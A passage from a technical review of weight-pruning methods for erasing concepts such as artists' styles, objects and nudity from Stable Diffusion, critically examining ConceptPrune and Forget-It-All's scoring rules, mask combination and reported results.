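Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight from hidden neuron j to output i, and ‖Hⱼ‖ is the norm of the neuron's activations, the square root of the sum of their squares over all prompts and image positions. For two activations of 3 and 4, the norm is 5, so a weight of −0.2 scores 0.2 × 5 = 1. The norm doesn't show where the neuron responds, and one position with an activation of 10 counts as much as a hundred positions with an activation of 1.

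Sun and colleagues delete the weights with the lowest scores, because the model can work without them. ConceptPrune instead deletes the k% of weights in each row of the matrix that score highest on prompts that name the concept. A row holds all the weights leading to one output, so if k is 2, the method deletes 100 weights from a row of 5,000. Ranking by row stops the method from cutting off any single output, but it also forces similar cuts in every layer, so ConceptPrune can't show whether one of the 16 layers matters more than the others.

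Many of these top weights would score just as high when the model generates a plain cat. The method therefore also requires a weight's score to be higher with the concept than without it. The paper calls weights that meet both conditions "skilled neurons".

### A contrast without a margin

The second condition doesn't say by how much the score must rise. Suppose three weights in a row have these scores, and the cut-off for the top 2% is 9:

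| Weight | Score with "Van Gogh" | Score without | In the top 2%? | Deleted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.01 | 10.00 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 9.50 | 12.00 | Yes | No |
| C | 3.00 | 0.50 | No | No |

ConceptPrune deletes weight A, whose score hardly changes when the painter's name is in the prompt, and keeps weight C, whose score rises sixfold. It ranks weights by their score with the concept rather than by the difference between the two scores, so it tends to delete weights that have high scores for every picture.

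The contrast is also coarser than it looks. Both scores contain the same |Wᵢⱼ|, so unless the weight is zero it cancels:

|Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Hⱼ with concept‖ > |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Hⱼ without‖ exactly when ‖Hⱼ with concept‖ > ‖Hⱼ without‖

All the weights leaving a neuron therefore pass or fail this condition together, so ConceptPrune prunes individual weights but decides neuron by neuron whether they relate to Van Gogh. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), a later paper on concept erasure, argues that polysemantic neurons limit how selectively methods like ConceptPrune can remove a single concept. Pruning individual weights might have reduced this problem, but the contrast doesn't distinguish between weights that leave the same neuron. If a neuron responds to both swirling brushwork and curly hair, its strongest outgoing weights can all qualify for pruning, including those that help only with hair.

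### Combining ten masks

These rules produce a separate mask for every denoising step. ConceptPrune takes the union of the masks from the first 10 of 50 steps, so it deletes any weight that qualifies in at least one of those 10. Pruning is permanent, so the weight is missing from all 50 steps.

If the mask for step 1 contains weights a, b and c, the mask for step 2 contains b, c and d, and the mask for step 3 contains c, d and e, the union contains all five. Only c appears in all three masks, and b, c and d appear in at least two. A union treats a weight that qualified once exactly like one that qualified every time. It can also only grow as the researcher adds steps, because no later mask can take a weight out again. (Forget-It-All, a later method, counts how persistently a weight responds.)

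Weights are likely to be selected by accident, because a weight has to qualify at only one of the ten steps and no margin is required. Suppose a weight always ranks in the top 2% but is unrelated to the concept. Random differences between the two pictures push its score up about half the time. If the steps were independent, its chance of qualifying at least once in ten would be 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%. Neighbouring steps aren't independent, since each starts from the previous picture, so the true chance is between 50% and nearly 100%.

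Chavhan and colleagues report that the union of the ten masks contains between 1% and 3% of the weights in the matrices they prune, or roughly 0.12% of the whole model. With k at 2% for styles and objects, ten masks that shared no weights could have covered up to 20%, so the same weights probably recur from step to step, which is some evidence of stability over the early steps. But a weight's size, one of the two parts of its score, never changes, so large weights would tend to recur whatever the picture contained. A mask covering 1% or more also suggests that a good part of the top 2% meets the contrast condition.

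To choose the number of steps, the researchers tried every value from 1 to 15 on one Van Gogh prompt and one parachute prompt and looked at the resulting images. Some of the concept survived when they used too few steps, and image quality fell noticeably beyond 10. They think this suggests that styles and objects form early in denoising.

The trial doesn't isolate timing, because every extra step can also delete more weights. The pictures might have deteriorated after step 10 because later steps involve weights needed for general content, or because the cut had become too large. Comparing the masks of steps 1 to 10 with equally large masks from steps 11 to 20 would have separated these explanations. The researchers varied the number of steps by concept, using 9 for nudity and 20 for changing the gender of the people in a picture, where they also raised k to 5%. They picked k by comparing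 how well different values erased the concept and preserved other pictures. The 0.12% is therefore the size of a cut that worked well, and a concept may depend on more or fewer weights.

### What disappeared and what survived

The original model generated nudity for 796 of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and the pruned model did so for 47, a fall of 94.1%. However, an attack with full access to the pruned model brought nudity back in 64.8% of attempts.

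Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026) reran ConceptPrune in *Forget-It-All* to compare it with their own method, and found a smaller effect. They counted exposed body parts rather than prompts. The count fell from 743 to 148 (80%) in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 718 to 94 (87%) in version 1.5.

For objects, Chavhan and colleagues ran the same kind of test used for CAD, erasing ten classes one at a time. The image classifier recognised the erased object in 1.7% of pictures on average, and the other nine in 85.9%. For UCE, which rewrites cross-attention weights, the figures were 2.7% and 80.2%.

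The figure for preserved objects is harder to interpret than the one for erased objects, because the comparison gives no result for the intact model and the figure varies between experiments. In the main comparison, which used Stable Diffusion 1.4, the figure for the other classes was 80.1% after pruning the weights for English springers (a breed of spaniel). In a separate trial of the same pruning method, it was 93.7%. For French horns, it fell from 88.2% in the main comparison to 74.5% in the separate trial. A different model version may account for these changes, but the gap of about six points between ConceptPrune and UCE seems less meaningful when results for the same method differ by about 14 points.

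ConceptPrune also acknowledges that erasing English springers removed a few related dog breeds. This is unsurprising because the method contrasts "an English springer in a garden" with "a garden". Only the first prompt includes a dog, so weights for fur, paws and animals in general can all qualify for removal. "A dog in a garden" would have been a better comparison. The table of preserved objects couldn't have revealed the damage, because the springer is the only dog among the ten classes. The only other animal is a fish, and the rest are things like churches, golf balls and petrol pumps.

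Erasing several objects at once does more damage to the objects that should be kept. ConceptPrune makes one mask per concept and takes their union, so it removes more weights with each added concept. When Deng and colleagues erased five of the ten classes together, the classifier recognised those five in only 2.7% of pictures, but its accuracy on the other five was 52.4%, against about 94% in the intact model. Accuracy was lowest for petrol pumps, one of the kept classes, at 22.5%. Chavhan and colleagues had warned that erasing a very large number of objects might harm image quality, but this drop came after erasing only five.

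### Separating painters from one another

Style erasure is hard to score as simply right or wrong, so the researchers used CLIP scores to measure how well each picture matched a prompt that named a painting and its artist, with lower scores counting as better erasure. They tested five artists with 50 prompts each, and 94% of the pruned models' pictures matched their prompts less well than the original model's did. This share was 100% for Monet and Picasso and 84% for Van Gogh, for whom two rival methods reached 96%. On ordinary prompts, the CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 29.9, so pruning also affected content unrelated to the artists. A generally worse picture also matches its prompt less well, so part of the apparent erasure could be general damage to the pictures.

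A more direct test of specificity is to erase Van Gogh and ask for the other four painters. The comparison below sets their scores after this cut beside their scores after a cut aimed at each of them:

| Painter | CLIP score with Van Gogh erased | CLIP score with this painter erased |
|---|---|---|
| Monet | 30.9 | 23.6 |
| Picasso | 29.9 | 25.3 |
| Da Vinci | 28.7 | 26.5 |
| Dali | 31.2 | 29.8 |

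Removing Monet's weights clearly lowers the Monet score more than removing Van Gogh's weights does. For Dali, removing his own weights lowered the score by only 1.4 points more than removing Van Gogh's. Either removing Dali's weights had little effect, or removing Van Gogh's weights had already lowered the Dali score considerably. We can't tell which without a score for each painter from the intact model.

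Chavhan and colleagues tested the claim of separate stores more directly by deleting the opposite set, weights that rank in the top k% but score lower when the prompt names the concept (like B in the earlier table). In their example pictures, deleting the skilled weights removes Van Gogh's style and keeps the object, while deleting the opposite set distorts the object and keeps the style. They conclude that the skilled weights are "solely responsible" for the concept.

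The test is well designed because both sets contain only high-scoring weights and differ only in the direction of the contrast. It suggests that the direction is informative even without a margin. But the evidence is a few pictures, with no count of how often the pattern held. "Solely" is also too strong, because a weight whose score rises slightly at step 3 and falls slightly at step 4 would belong to the skilled set at one step and to the opposite set at the next.

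The researchers didn't repeat the search with other objects in the prompts or other starting noise, so it is unknown how much these masks would change if either were different.

### Which layer holds the concept?

ConceptPrune prunes only the second feed-forward matrix because it worked best when Chavhan and colleagues tried pruning several kinds of matrix in the same way. Deng and colleagues later ran similar trials with a related score. The object figures in the first two columns below are averages over four classes erased one at a time. For the fourth column, Deng and colleagues erased all ten classes at once.

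| Weights pruned | Erased objects still recognised, Chavhan (%) | Other objects recognised, Chavhan (%) | Fall in nudity, Chavhan (%) | Erased objects still recognised, Deng (%) | Body parts detected, Deng |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second feed-forward matrix | 2.2 | 82.8 | 94.1 | 1.9 | 32 |
| First feed-forward matrix | 32.8 | 78.5 | 67.8 | 7.0 | 56 |
| Cross-attention values | 29.4 | 77.8 | 46.2 | 73.4 | 240 |
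| Cross-attention keys | – | – | – | 38.9 | 126 |
| Self-attention values | – | – | – | 80.8 | 190 |
| Self-attention keys | – | – | – | 78.4 | 205 |
| Second feed-forward matrix of the text encoder | 24.0 | 62.9 | 9.1 | – | – |

Both groups got by far the best results from pruning the second feed-forward matrix. Their results for the other weights differ more. Deng and colleagues could erase objects almost as well from the first feed-forward matrix, with some loss of image quality, while Chavhan and colleagues' earlier trials left a third of the objects recognisable. Chavhan and colleagues gave no figures for cross-attention keys because pruning them visibly distorted objects and textures. In Deng and colleagues' trials, the CLIP score on ordinary prompts was slightly higher after pruning the keys (29.74) than after pruning the second feed-forward matrix (29.46).

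The rows also contain exceptions. Pruning the cross-attention values worked better on Dali's style, bringing his CLIP score down to 27.7, compared with 29.8 for the feed-forward matrix. Pruning the keys reduced garbage trucks to 0.7% but left French horns at 97.8%. Oddly, for two of the eight body parts in the nudity counts, Deng and colleagues detected more exposure after pruning the cross-attention values than in the intact model.

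*ActErase* (2026), which replaces activations instead of deleting weights, also favours feed-forward layers. It argues that these layers encode specialised visual patterns without the wide-ranging interactions of attention. It also cites ConceptPrune's results as a reason to look there, so its choice of layer isn't independent evidence. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (2024) identifies concept neurons outside the transformer blocks, after the last convolution in the model's ResNet blocks, which process neighbouring image positions together. Neither ConceptPrune nor ActErase includes the ResNet blocks in its layer trials.

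The trials establish where this way of pruning works. They would also show where the concept is if the Wanda score were equally good at finding it in every layer, but there is reason to doubt that. Apart from the matrix in the text encoder, the second feed-forward matrix is the only one in the table whose inputs come straight from a nonlinearity. Its input neurons can stay close to zero until their pattern appears, so a large activation is informative. The inputs to the attention matrices are entries of ordinary vectors, which take large positive and negative values for all kinds of content. If an entry changes from 5 to −5 when the prompt names Van Gogh, its norm stays the same and the contrast does not detect the change.

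Chavhan and colleagues support their choice with a second measurement, which has the same bias. They compared the activation norms of the most active neurons with and without the concept, and found a clear difference only at the second feed-forward matrix. Since the norm is already part of the score, this comparison shows why the score works there, but it can't detect a concept that changes the sign or direction of activations in the other layers.

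The CAD results from Nguyen and colleagues offer a check on this, because their gradient score tracks a weight's effect all the way to the objective. They also got the best results from the feed-forward layers, with 1.8% of erased objects still recognisable, which supports the ranking at the top of the table. But removing self-attention weights left only 5.3% of objects recognisable in their trials, against around 80% in those of Deng and colleagues. The numbers of deleted weights and erased objects also differed, so the choice of score can't explain the whole gap. Still, self-attention seems nearly irrelevant under one score and nearly as good as the best layer under the other, so its ranking is a poor basis for mapping where concepts are.

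### NeurErase and the neurons in cross-attention

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method, NeurErase, which targets the layer that did badly in these trials. It identifies neurons related to a concept in the value projections of cross-attention and deactivates them during early denoising steps. The paper's summary gives neither the score used to select neurons nor the success rate, so it doesn't establish that deactivating them erases a concept as well as removing feed-forward weights does. If it does, the difference from these trials could come from the timing, the score or the unit.

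Timing is the weakest of these explanations. Pruning removes a weight at every denoising step, so it should remove at least as much of the concept as temporarily disabling the same weights. Switching neurons off for only the first few steps would leave the later steps unchanged, and could let a researcher silence more neurons before image quality drops. That might improve specificity, but it doesn't explain why so many objects still appeared after Deng and colleagues pruned the value matrices.

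However, because of how ConceptPrune combines masks across time steps, the layer trials may have deleted different shares of weights from each kind of matrix. The inputs to the value matrices depend only on the prompt, so their mask is the same at all ten steps, and taking the union adds no weights. At k = 2%, the method can therefore delete at most 2% of the value weights, whereas the union for a feed-forward matrix can grow past that. This is probably a small part of the difference, since the feed-forward masks reached only about 3%.

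The score is a better candidate. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that in the key and value matrices, a concept's meaning depends more on the directions of neurons than on their magnitudes. Wanda uses only the sizes of weights and inputs, so it ignores the signs that determine a direction. Part of the paper's evidence is an experiment in which rotating each neuron independently badly degraded overall image quality. This shows that directions matter for generating any image, but it is less clear evidence about particular concepts. A better score also doesn't seem to be enough. When Nguyen and colleagues used gradients to choose cross-attention weights, 25.4% of the erased objects remained recognisable, and recognition of other objects fell to 42.3%.

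The remaining difference is whether the unit removed is a single weight or a whole neuron. Suppose a value neuron receives 0.1 from each of 100 input channels when the prompt names Van Gogh, for a total of 10. Pruning 2% of its weights leaves 9.8, while silencing the neuron removes the whole signal. Now suppose a feed-forward output also receives 10, but 8 of that comes from a single hidden neuron. Deleting the weight from that neuron leaves 2. In this example the concept is present in both layers, but pruning individual weights would reveal it only in the feed-forward layer. NeurErase and the layer trials could therefore both be right.

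Other work on cross-attention suggests that concepts are spread out in roughly this way. Bae, Jo and colleagues analysed the circuits that carry values to the layer's output, and found concepts in subspaces with few dimensions, spanning several attention heads. Changing the components they identified changed the concept in the picture. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) describes a family of methods that make use of this. Given a direction t recorded for the concept, they remove the part of a token's value vector v that lies along t. At full strength:

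v_erased = v − (⟨t, v⟩ / ⟨t, t⟩) · t

where ⟨t, v⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If t is (1, 1) and v is (3, 1), the fraction is 4/2, so the method subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1), which is at right angles to t. Silencing the first neuron would leave (0, 1) instead, and silencing the second would leave (3, 0). Both still contain some of the concept.

The finding that explains why pruning weights fails in cross-attention also gives reason to expect problems with silencing neurons there. If a concept lies along a direction that many neurons share, no small set of them will match it exactly. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* points out that this direction can also contain structure that other concepts need, such as the general form of a face.

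*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports two ways that switching off whole neurons can fail. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, switching off 23 neurons identified for Van Gogh helped to remove the style but also changed unrelated pictures, such as one of a realistic man. Switching off all 14 neurons identified for dogs did not stop the model from drawing dogs.

The layer trials compared different layers without varying the unit removed, whether whole neurons or single weights. To find out whether the unit explains the disagreement, researchers would have to score both units in both layers with the same method, then compare removals that do equal damage to ordinary pictures. If silencing value neurons then erased as much as pruning feed-forward weights, the choice of layer would depend on the unit. Otherwise, the evidence that the model stores concepts in its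 feed-forward layers would be much stronger.

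## Forget-It-All: keeping only weights that respond persistently

ConceptPrune deletes a weight even if it qualifies at only one of the first ten denoising steps, and it has no rule for sparing weights that most pictures need. Deng and colleagues designed Forget-It-All (FIA) to fix both problems and to erase several concepts together, such as ten kinds of object or five painters' styles. FIA favours deleting weights that respond to a concept at many steps. When it combines the masks for different concepts, it spares the weights that respond to most of them. Like ConceptPrune, it needs no training and prunes the second matrix of each feed-forward layer, which did best in the layer trials.

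In this paper, too, a "neuron" is a single weight. "Spatial" selection refers to a weight's position in the matrix, not to regions of the image.

### A score that takes the output into account

For the weight from input channel j to output channel i, the score at one denoising step is

U = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖ · |cos(Xⱼ, Yᵢ)|

Here Xⱼ contains the activations of the input channel at every image position, and Yᵢ contains the values of the output channel at the same positions. The first two factors are the Wanda score that ConceptPrune uses, and Forget-It-All adds the cosine. Its absolute value is 1 when the input varies over the image in proportion to the output, whether with the same or the opposite sign, and 0 when the two patterns are orthogonal.

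Suppose the input channel has activations of 3 and 4 at the only two image positions, and the weight is 0.2. The Wanda score is 0.2 × 5 = 1. If the output is 6 and 8, the cosine is 1, so FIA's score is also 1. If other weights leading to the same output make it 4 and −3 instead, the cosine and FIA's score are both 0. The weight still adds 0.6 and 0.8 to that output, but this pattern doesn't match the output's.

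Without the absolute values, the score would have a simple meaning. The norm of Xⱼ cancels, which leaves Wᵢⱼ · ⟨Xⱼ, Yᵢ⟩ / ‖Yᵢ‖, and because the output is the sum of its weighted inputs, these signed scores add up over all input channels to

Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · ⟨Xⱼ, Yᵢ⟩ / ‖Yᵢ‖ = ⟨Yᵢ, Yᵢ⟩ / ‖Yᵢ‖ = ‖Yᵢ‖

So each weight's score would be its contribution to the output's total strength, and a weight that reduces that strength would get a negative score.

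FIA discards this sign. Suppose two input channels each have activations of 3 and 4, and their weights are 2 and −1. The output is then 3 and 4, with a norm of 5, and the signed scores are 10 and −5. FIA gives the second weight a score of 5, half that of the first, although deleting it would double the output. CAD's gradient score distinguishes promoters from suppressors, which FIA can fail to separate. Even a signed version of FIA's score would only describe a weight's effect on its own output channel, not on the final image.

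The cosine does remove one weakness of ConceptPrune, in which all the weights leaving a neuron pass or fail the contrast together. FIA's score also depends on the output each weight leads to. If a neuron responds to both swirling brushwork and curly hair, FIA can select its weight to an output active for brushwork without selecting its weight to an output active for hair. This makes the selection finer, but the output channels can be polysemantic too.

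### A contrast with a margin

FIA scores every weight on contrast prompts, such as "a golf ball on the table" and the base prompt "a table". It then computes

S = max(0, μ_c − μ_b − σ_b)

where μ_c is the weight's mean score with the concept, μ_b is its mean score on the base prompts, and σ_b is the standard deviation on the base prompts. A weight gets a positive value only if its score rises by more than it normally varies between base prompts.

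This would change the result in the earlier ConceptPrune example, where weight A scored 10.01 with Van Gogh's name and 10.00 without, and weight C scored 3.00 and 0.50. ConceptPrune deleted A and kept C. If σ_b is 0.4 for both, FIA gives A a score of 0 and C a score of 2.1, because it ranks weights by how much their scores rise. Large weights still have an advantage, since |Wᵢⱼ| multiplies all three terms.

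Deng and colleagues call a rise that passes this margin "statistically significant", but the margin isn't a significance test in the usual sense, because it doesn't account for the number of prompts or the variation among the concept prompts. With ten prompts of each kind and an equal spread, a weight unrelated to the concept would still pass by chance roughly 1% to 3% of the time. A matrix can contain millions of weights, and FIA never selects more than about 3% of them for a concept, so the ranking that follows has to separate real responses from accidental ones.

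### Strength and persistence over time

Each weight now has one value of S for every denoising step, and FIA combines them as follows:

A = ½ · (average of S over the steps) + ½ · (share of steps at which S exceeds a threshold)

Forget-It-All sets the threshold separately for each layer and step so that a fixed share of the layer's weights, usually 5%, exceeds it. The first half of the formula measures how strongly a weight responds, and the second half measures how persistently it responds. Deng and colleagues added the second half because just summing over the steps would give too much importance to weights that respond strongly but briefly.

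The next table uses numbers invented for this report to show the effect over ten steps, with the threshold at 0.5 throughout.

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Values of S | 8 at one step, 0 at the other nine | 0.7 at every step |
| Sum | 8 | 7 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Share of steps above the threshold | 0.1 | 1 |
| Score under FIA's rule | 0.45 | 0.85 |

Weight A ranks higher under a sum, while weight B ranks higher under FIA's rule. ConceptPrune's union would include both if a weight only had to pass the threshold at one step to enter the mask.

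But the result depends on the scale of the scores. If we multiply all the values of S and the threshold by ten, the pattern of responses doesn't change. The averages become 8 and 7, while the shares stay at 0.1 and 1. FIA's rule now gives weight A 4.05 and weight B 4.00, so the weight that responds briefly ranks higher.

This happens because the persistence half of the formula cannot exceed 0.5, while the strength half has no upper limit. The rule therefore mostly counts steps when the scores are far below 1, and persistence hardly matters when they are far above 1. The formula doesn't put the scores on a common scale, and they can easily differ between layers. A layer with four times as many image positions and similar activations would have scores twice as large, because ‖Xⱼ‖ adds up squares over all positions. The same rule could therefore favour persistent weights in one layer and ones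 that respond only briefly in another. Dividing the scores in each layer by their largest value would be a simple remedy.

Deng and colleagues' ablations vary the share of weights that FIA spares, the kind of matrix it prunes and how it selects weights within the matrix. None replaces the time rule with a plain average or a union, so FIA's good results are evidence for the whole method but not specifically for persistence.

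Persistence is also usually measured over a short period. The formula covers all denoising steps (50 in the experiments), but Deng and colleagues report that scoring only the first 10 is enough in most cases. When only those steps are scored, a weight that responds from step 1 to step 10 and then stops counts as fully persistent, although its share over all 50 steps would be 0.2, and a weight that responds only from step 11 onwards doesn't count.

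*Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) provides independent evidence that the early steps matter most. It examines when a concept becomes unavoidable in two versions of Stable Diffusion, using a prompt with the concept and one without it. Attempts to delete a concept began to fail early in denoising. The weights that establish the concept have presumably had much of their effect by then, so it makes sense to look for them at the start. However, the point of failure varied between concepts and between prompts, so ten steps may be more than some concepts need and too few for others.

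### Selecting by position in the matrix

FIA next ranks the weights by their combined scores, once among the incoming weights of each output channel and once across the whole layer. It selects the same fixed percentage of top-scoring weights from each ranking, and the mask for the concept contains only the weights selected both times.

For example, a layer with two output channels and four input channels might have these scores:

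| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At 25%, the channel rule selects one weight per output, and these have scores of 9 and 3. The layer rule selects the two highest-scoring weights in the table, which have scores of 9 and 8. Only the weight with a score of 9 is in both selections.

ConceptPrune, by contrast, ranks weights only within each output, so the weight with a score of 3 would pass its first filter even though the layer contains a much stronger one. The channel rule limits how much any single output can lose, but it doesn't guarantee an even spread. Output 2 loses nothing in the example, although Deng and colleagues write that their selection stays evenly distributed over the channels. Like ConceptPrune, FIA applies the same percentage in every layer, so it can't show which layers matter most.

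When Deng and colleagues erased ten objects at once, a classifier still recognised the objects in 1.9% of pictures with both rules, 2.4% with the channel rule alone and 2.8% with the layer rule alone. The CLIP scores on ordinary prompts were 29.46, 29.67 and 29.82 respectively. When they erased nudity, 32 exposed body parts remained with both rules, compared with 42 and 49 with the single rules.

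These results are hard to explain. The combined mask for a concept is always a subset of each single-rule mask, and deleting fewer weights would normally erase less and do less damage. Here the combined mask erased more and did slightly more damage. One possible reason is that FIA's next stage spares weights that are in most of the masks. Larger masks overlap more, so more weights would be spared. This is only a guess, but the differences in the object trial are small enough that it could account for them.

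### Sparing weights that most concepts share

At this point FIA has one mask per concept. Deng and colleagues found that erasing ten concepts by deleting every weight that appears in any mask severely harmed image quality. A few weights were in most or all of the masks, and they reasoned that these weights, which they call concept-agnostic, must do something broadly useful.

FIA counts how many of the C masks contain each weight. With α as the chosen ratio, it spares a weight if the count is at least

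⌈α · C⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. It deletes all other weights that are in at least one mask. For ten objects and α = 0.6, a weight must be in six masks to be spared.

The masks for ten objects contained 207,571 different weights in total. Deng and colleagues tried several values of α:

| Weights spared | Number spared | Erased objects still recognised (%) | CLIP score on ordinary prompts |
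|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.6 | 28.32 |
| In at least 8 of 10 masks | 127 | 1.7 | 29.12 |
| In at least 6 of 10 masks | 1,348 | 1.9 | 29.46 |
| In at least 4 of 10 masks | 6,014 | 5.2 | 29.78 |
| Intact model | – | 90.3 | 31.42 |

Deleting everything lowered the CLIP score by 3.10. Sparing only 127 weights, about one in 1,600 of those selected, won back 0.80 of that, and the objects stayed erased. Sparing another 1,221 won back 0.34 more. After that, the cost in returning objects grew faster than the gain in quality. Deng and colleagues settled on 1,348, which still leaves almost two-thirds of the original loss. (Their main results give 29.56 for what appears to be the same setting, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little.)

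These 127 weights evidently matter to ordinary pictures, but the trial doesn't show that this is because most of the concepts share them. A weight's score for every concept depends partly on its size, so the weights that recur across masks are probably among the largest in their layers. Sparing the 127 largest selected weights, regardless of how many masks they are in, might have helped just as much. The trial didn't test this, or test sparing 127 selected weights at random.

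Tests with random masks have undermined a similar explanation before. SalUn, an unlearning method, uses gradients to find the weights most relevant to a concept and modifies only those. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) repeats the procedure in image classifiers with random masks of the same size. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the random masks did about as well as SalUn's. The largest gap was 5.7 percentage points, for frogs, where SalUn's mask did worse. With 100 classes, the results varied more, but neither kind of mask had a consistent advantage.

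Even so, a random mask as small as FIA's would probably leave the ten objects intact. Retraining can adapt whichever weights it is allowed to change, but FIA only deletes weights, and in experiments by Chang and colleagues, silencing random neurons had almost no effect on a memorised text. The effect of sparing random weights from deletion is much less clear, and that comparison is needed to support the idea of concept-agnostic weights.

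Of the 207,571 weights, 42,562 (about 21%) were in the masks of at least two objects, and the other 79% were in only one. If the masks were unrelated to one another and had the sizes that Deng and colleagues recommend, at most about 6% of the weights would be in more than one mask, and practically none would be in six. The objects therefore share more weights than expected by chance, though some of this overlap again probably reflects large weights.

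### Ten objects at once, then five

Deng and colleagues report that FIA did better on the full ten-object erasure task than ConceptPrune and UCE, which rewrites cross-attention weights. ConceptPrune left the objects recognisable in 7.3% of pictures, with a CLIP score of 27.93, and UCE left them recognisable in 8.6%, with a score of 29.25. SalUn preserved slightly more quality than FIA, with a score of 29.93, but left the objects recognisable in 23.2% of pictures.

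Even without sparing any weights, FIA beat ConceptPrune on both measures, scoring 1.6% and 28.32. Its stronger erasure must therefore come from how it selects weights for each concept. Most of the improvement in quality comes from sparing weights.

Part of the advantage in erasure may also come from using larger masks for some objects. Deng and colleagues used 0.7% of the weights for seven of the objects but 3% for golf balls, parachutes and petrol pumps, which they found harder to erase. ConceptPrune did worst on golf balls, leaving them in 33.2% of pictures. Without that class, its average would be 4.5%. A method that uses four times as many weights for difficult objects should do better on them.

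To test specificity, Deng and colleagues used FIA to erase five of the ten objects. The erased objects remained in 2.1% of pictures. The classifier recognised the other five in 76.7%, compared with 52.4% after ConceptPrune and about 94% in the intact model. (Averaging the per-class figures gives 76.4% for FIA and 53.7% for ConceptPrune.) FIA avoids more than half of the damage that ConceptPrune does, but it still lowers recognition of the untouched objects by about 18 percentage points. Recognition of petrol pumps fell furthest, from 94.7% to 67.9%.

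To summarise the balance, Deng and colleagues use a harmonic mean. If P is the accuracy on the preserved objects and F the accuracy on the erased ones:

overall score = 2 · P · (1 − F) / (P + 1 − F)

FIA scores 86.0, UCE 81.7 and ConceptPrune 68.1. The formula is a reasonable way to avoid rewarding methods that preserve everything because they erase nothing. But it compares P with 100% rather than with the intact model's P, so it doesn't directly measure the harm erasure causes.

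Nudity was easier to remove without visible harm. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, FIA reduced the number of detected body parts from 743 to 32, compared with 148 for ConceptPrune, and the CLIP score for ordinary prompts fell only from 31.34 to 31.18. FIA also worked on the larger model SDXL, where the body-part count fell from 799 to 38 and the figure for ten objects together fell from 91.5% to 3.2%. An attack with full access to the model still succeeded in 61.7% of attempts, only slightly less than the 64.8% for ConceptPrune. Choosing the weights more carefully improved results on ordinary prompts much more than resistance to attack.

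With five painters erased together, FIA's average CLIP score on prompts naming their works was 27.45, against 27.90 for ConceptPrune. On ordinary prompts, FIA scored 30.56 and ConceptPrune 29.76. FIA's main gain was again in quality, and ConceptPrune erased Van Gogh and Monet slightly more. The intact model's score of 42.10 for the painters is difficult to reconcile with the other results. For ESD, a fine-tuning method, the average fell from 42.10 to 33.62, although only 39.2% of the pictures scored lower. Those pictures would have had to lose an average of more than 21 points. The comparison between methods is probably more reliable than the size of the fall from the intact model's score.

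### More concepts, more damage

Deng and colleagues tested FIA on longer lists by adding 40 everyday classes, including zebras, bicycles, umbrellas and pizza. As they erased more classes, the classifier recognised a smaller share of the erased objects for FIA, UCE and ConceptPrune. Worse pictures could explain some of this drop, because a classifier recognises fewer objects in them, and the quality of ordinary pictures declined for every method, though most slowly for FIA. Deng and colleagues put the practical limit at 45 objects, based on the quality they consider acceptable, and expect the damage to grow as lists reach into the hundreds.

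This approach removes more weights for each new concept, so some decline is unavoidable. *Forget Many, Forget Right*, which proposes another method for erasing many concepts, describes a similar problem in methods that rewrite weights. Changes made for different concepts can conflict, and they degrade similar content that nobody wanted to erase.

FIA's threshold for sparing weights also rises with the number of concepts to be erased. At α = 0.6 and 50 concepts, a weight must be in 30 masks to be spared. Only nine of the 50 concepts are animals, so a weight that helps to draw every animal would normally be in about nine masks, and FIA would delete it. FIA would spare the same weight if the user were erasing only animals.

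### Generality counted over the wrong list

The animal example shows a basic limitation of the rule. FIA determines whether a weight is general using only the concepts to be erased, not anything it should preserve.

Removing the English springer with ConceptPrune also affected related breeds, and FIA is likely to have the same problem. FIA uses similar contrast prompts, so weights that help to draw any dog can enter the springer's mask. The springer is the only dog among the ten objects, so those weights are probably in too few masks to be spared, and FIA treats them as specific to springers.

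Sparing shared weights therefore answers the objection about polysemantic neurons in *Concept Acupuncturist* only when several of the concepts that share a weight are on the list to be erased. FIA does not distinguish a weight that serves only one erased object from a weight that also serves 20 objects the user wants to keep.

The rule has the opposite problem when the concepts to be erased resemble one another. For the five painters, each comparison pairs a prompt like "a cat in the style of Monet" with "a cat". A weight that makes a picture look painted could be in all five masks, and FIA would spare it as concept-agnostic. This may be why Deng and colleagues needed a stricter setting for styles. At α = 0.6, FIA spares weights in at least three of the five masks, and at their recommended value of 0.8, only those in at least four.

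With one concept, the rule as written would prune nothing. The threshold is ⌈0.6 × 1⌉ = 1, and every selected weight is in one mask, so FIA would spare them all. Yet Deng and colleagues report that one word, such as "naked", is enough to erase nudity effectively, so they must have made an exception to the rule in that case. With two words, "naked" and "sexual", the threshold is two, and the rule spares exactly the weights in both words' masks, which are the ones most likely to matter for nudity.

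A better approach is to look for general weights with unrelated prompts. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models*, do this for a different purpose. They teach Stable Diffusion 1.5 new subjects one after another, such as a user's pet, and retrain only a few weights for each so that the model doesn't forget the earlier ones. They score weights in the key and value matrices of cross-attention with a version of the Wanda score, using captions of the user's photographs as input. Their rule is

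concept weights = (selected for every photograph) and not (selected for all 20 unrelated prompts)

They found that around 53% of the selected weights recurred whatever the prompt was.

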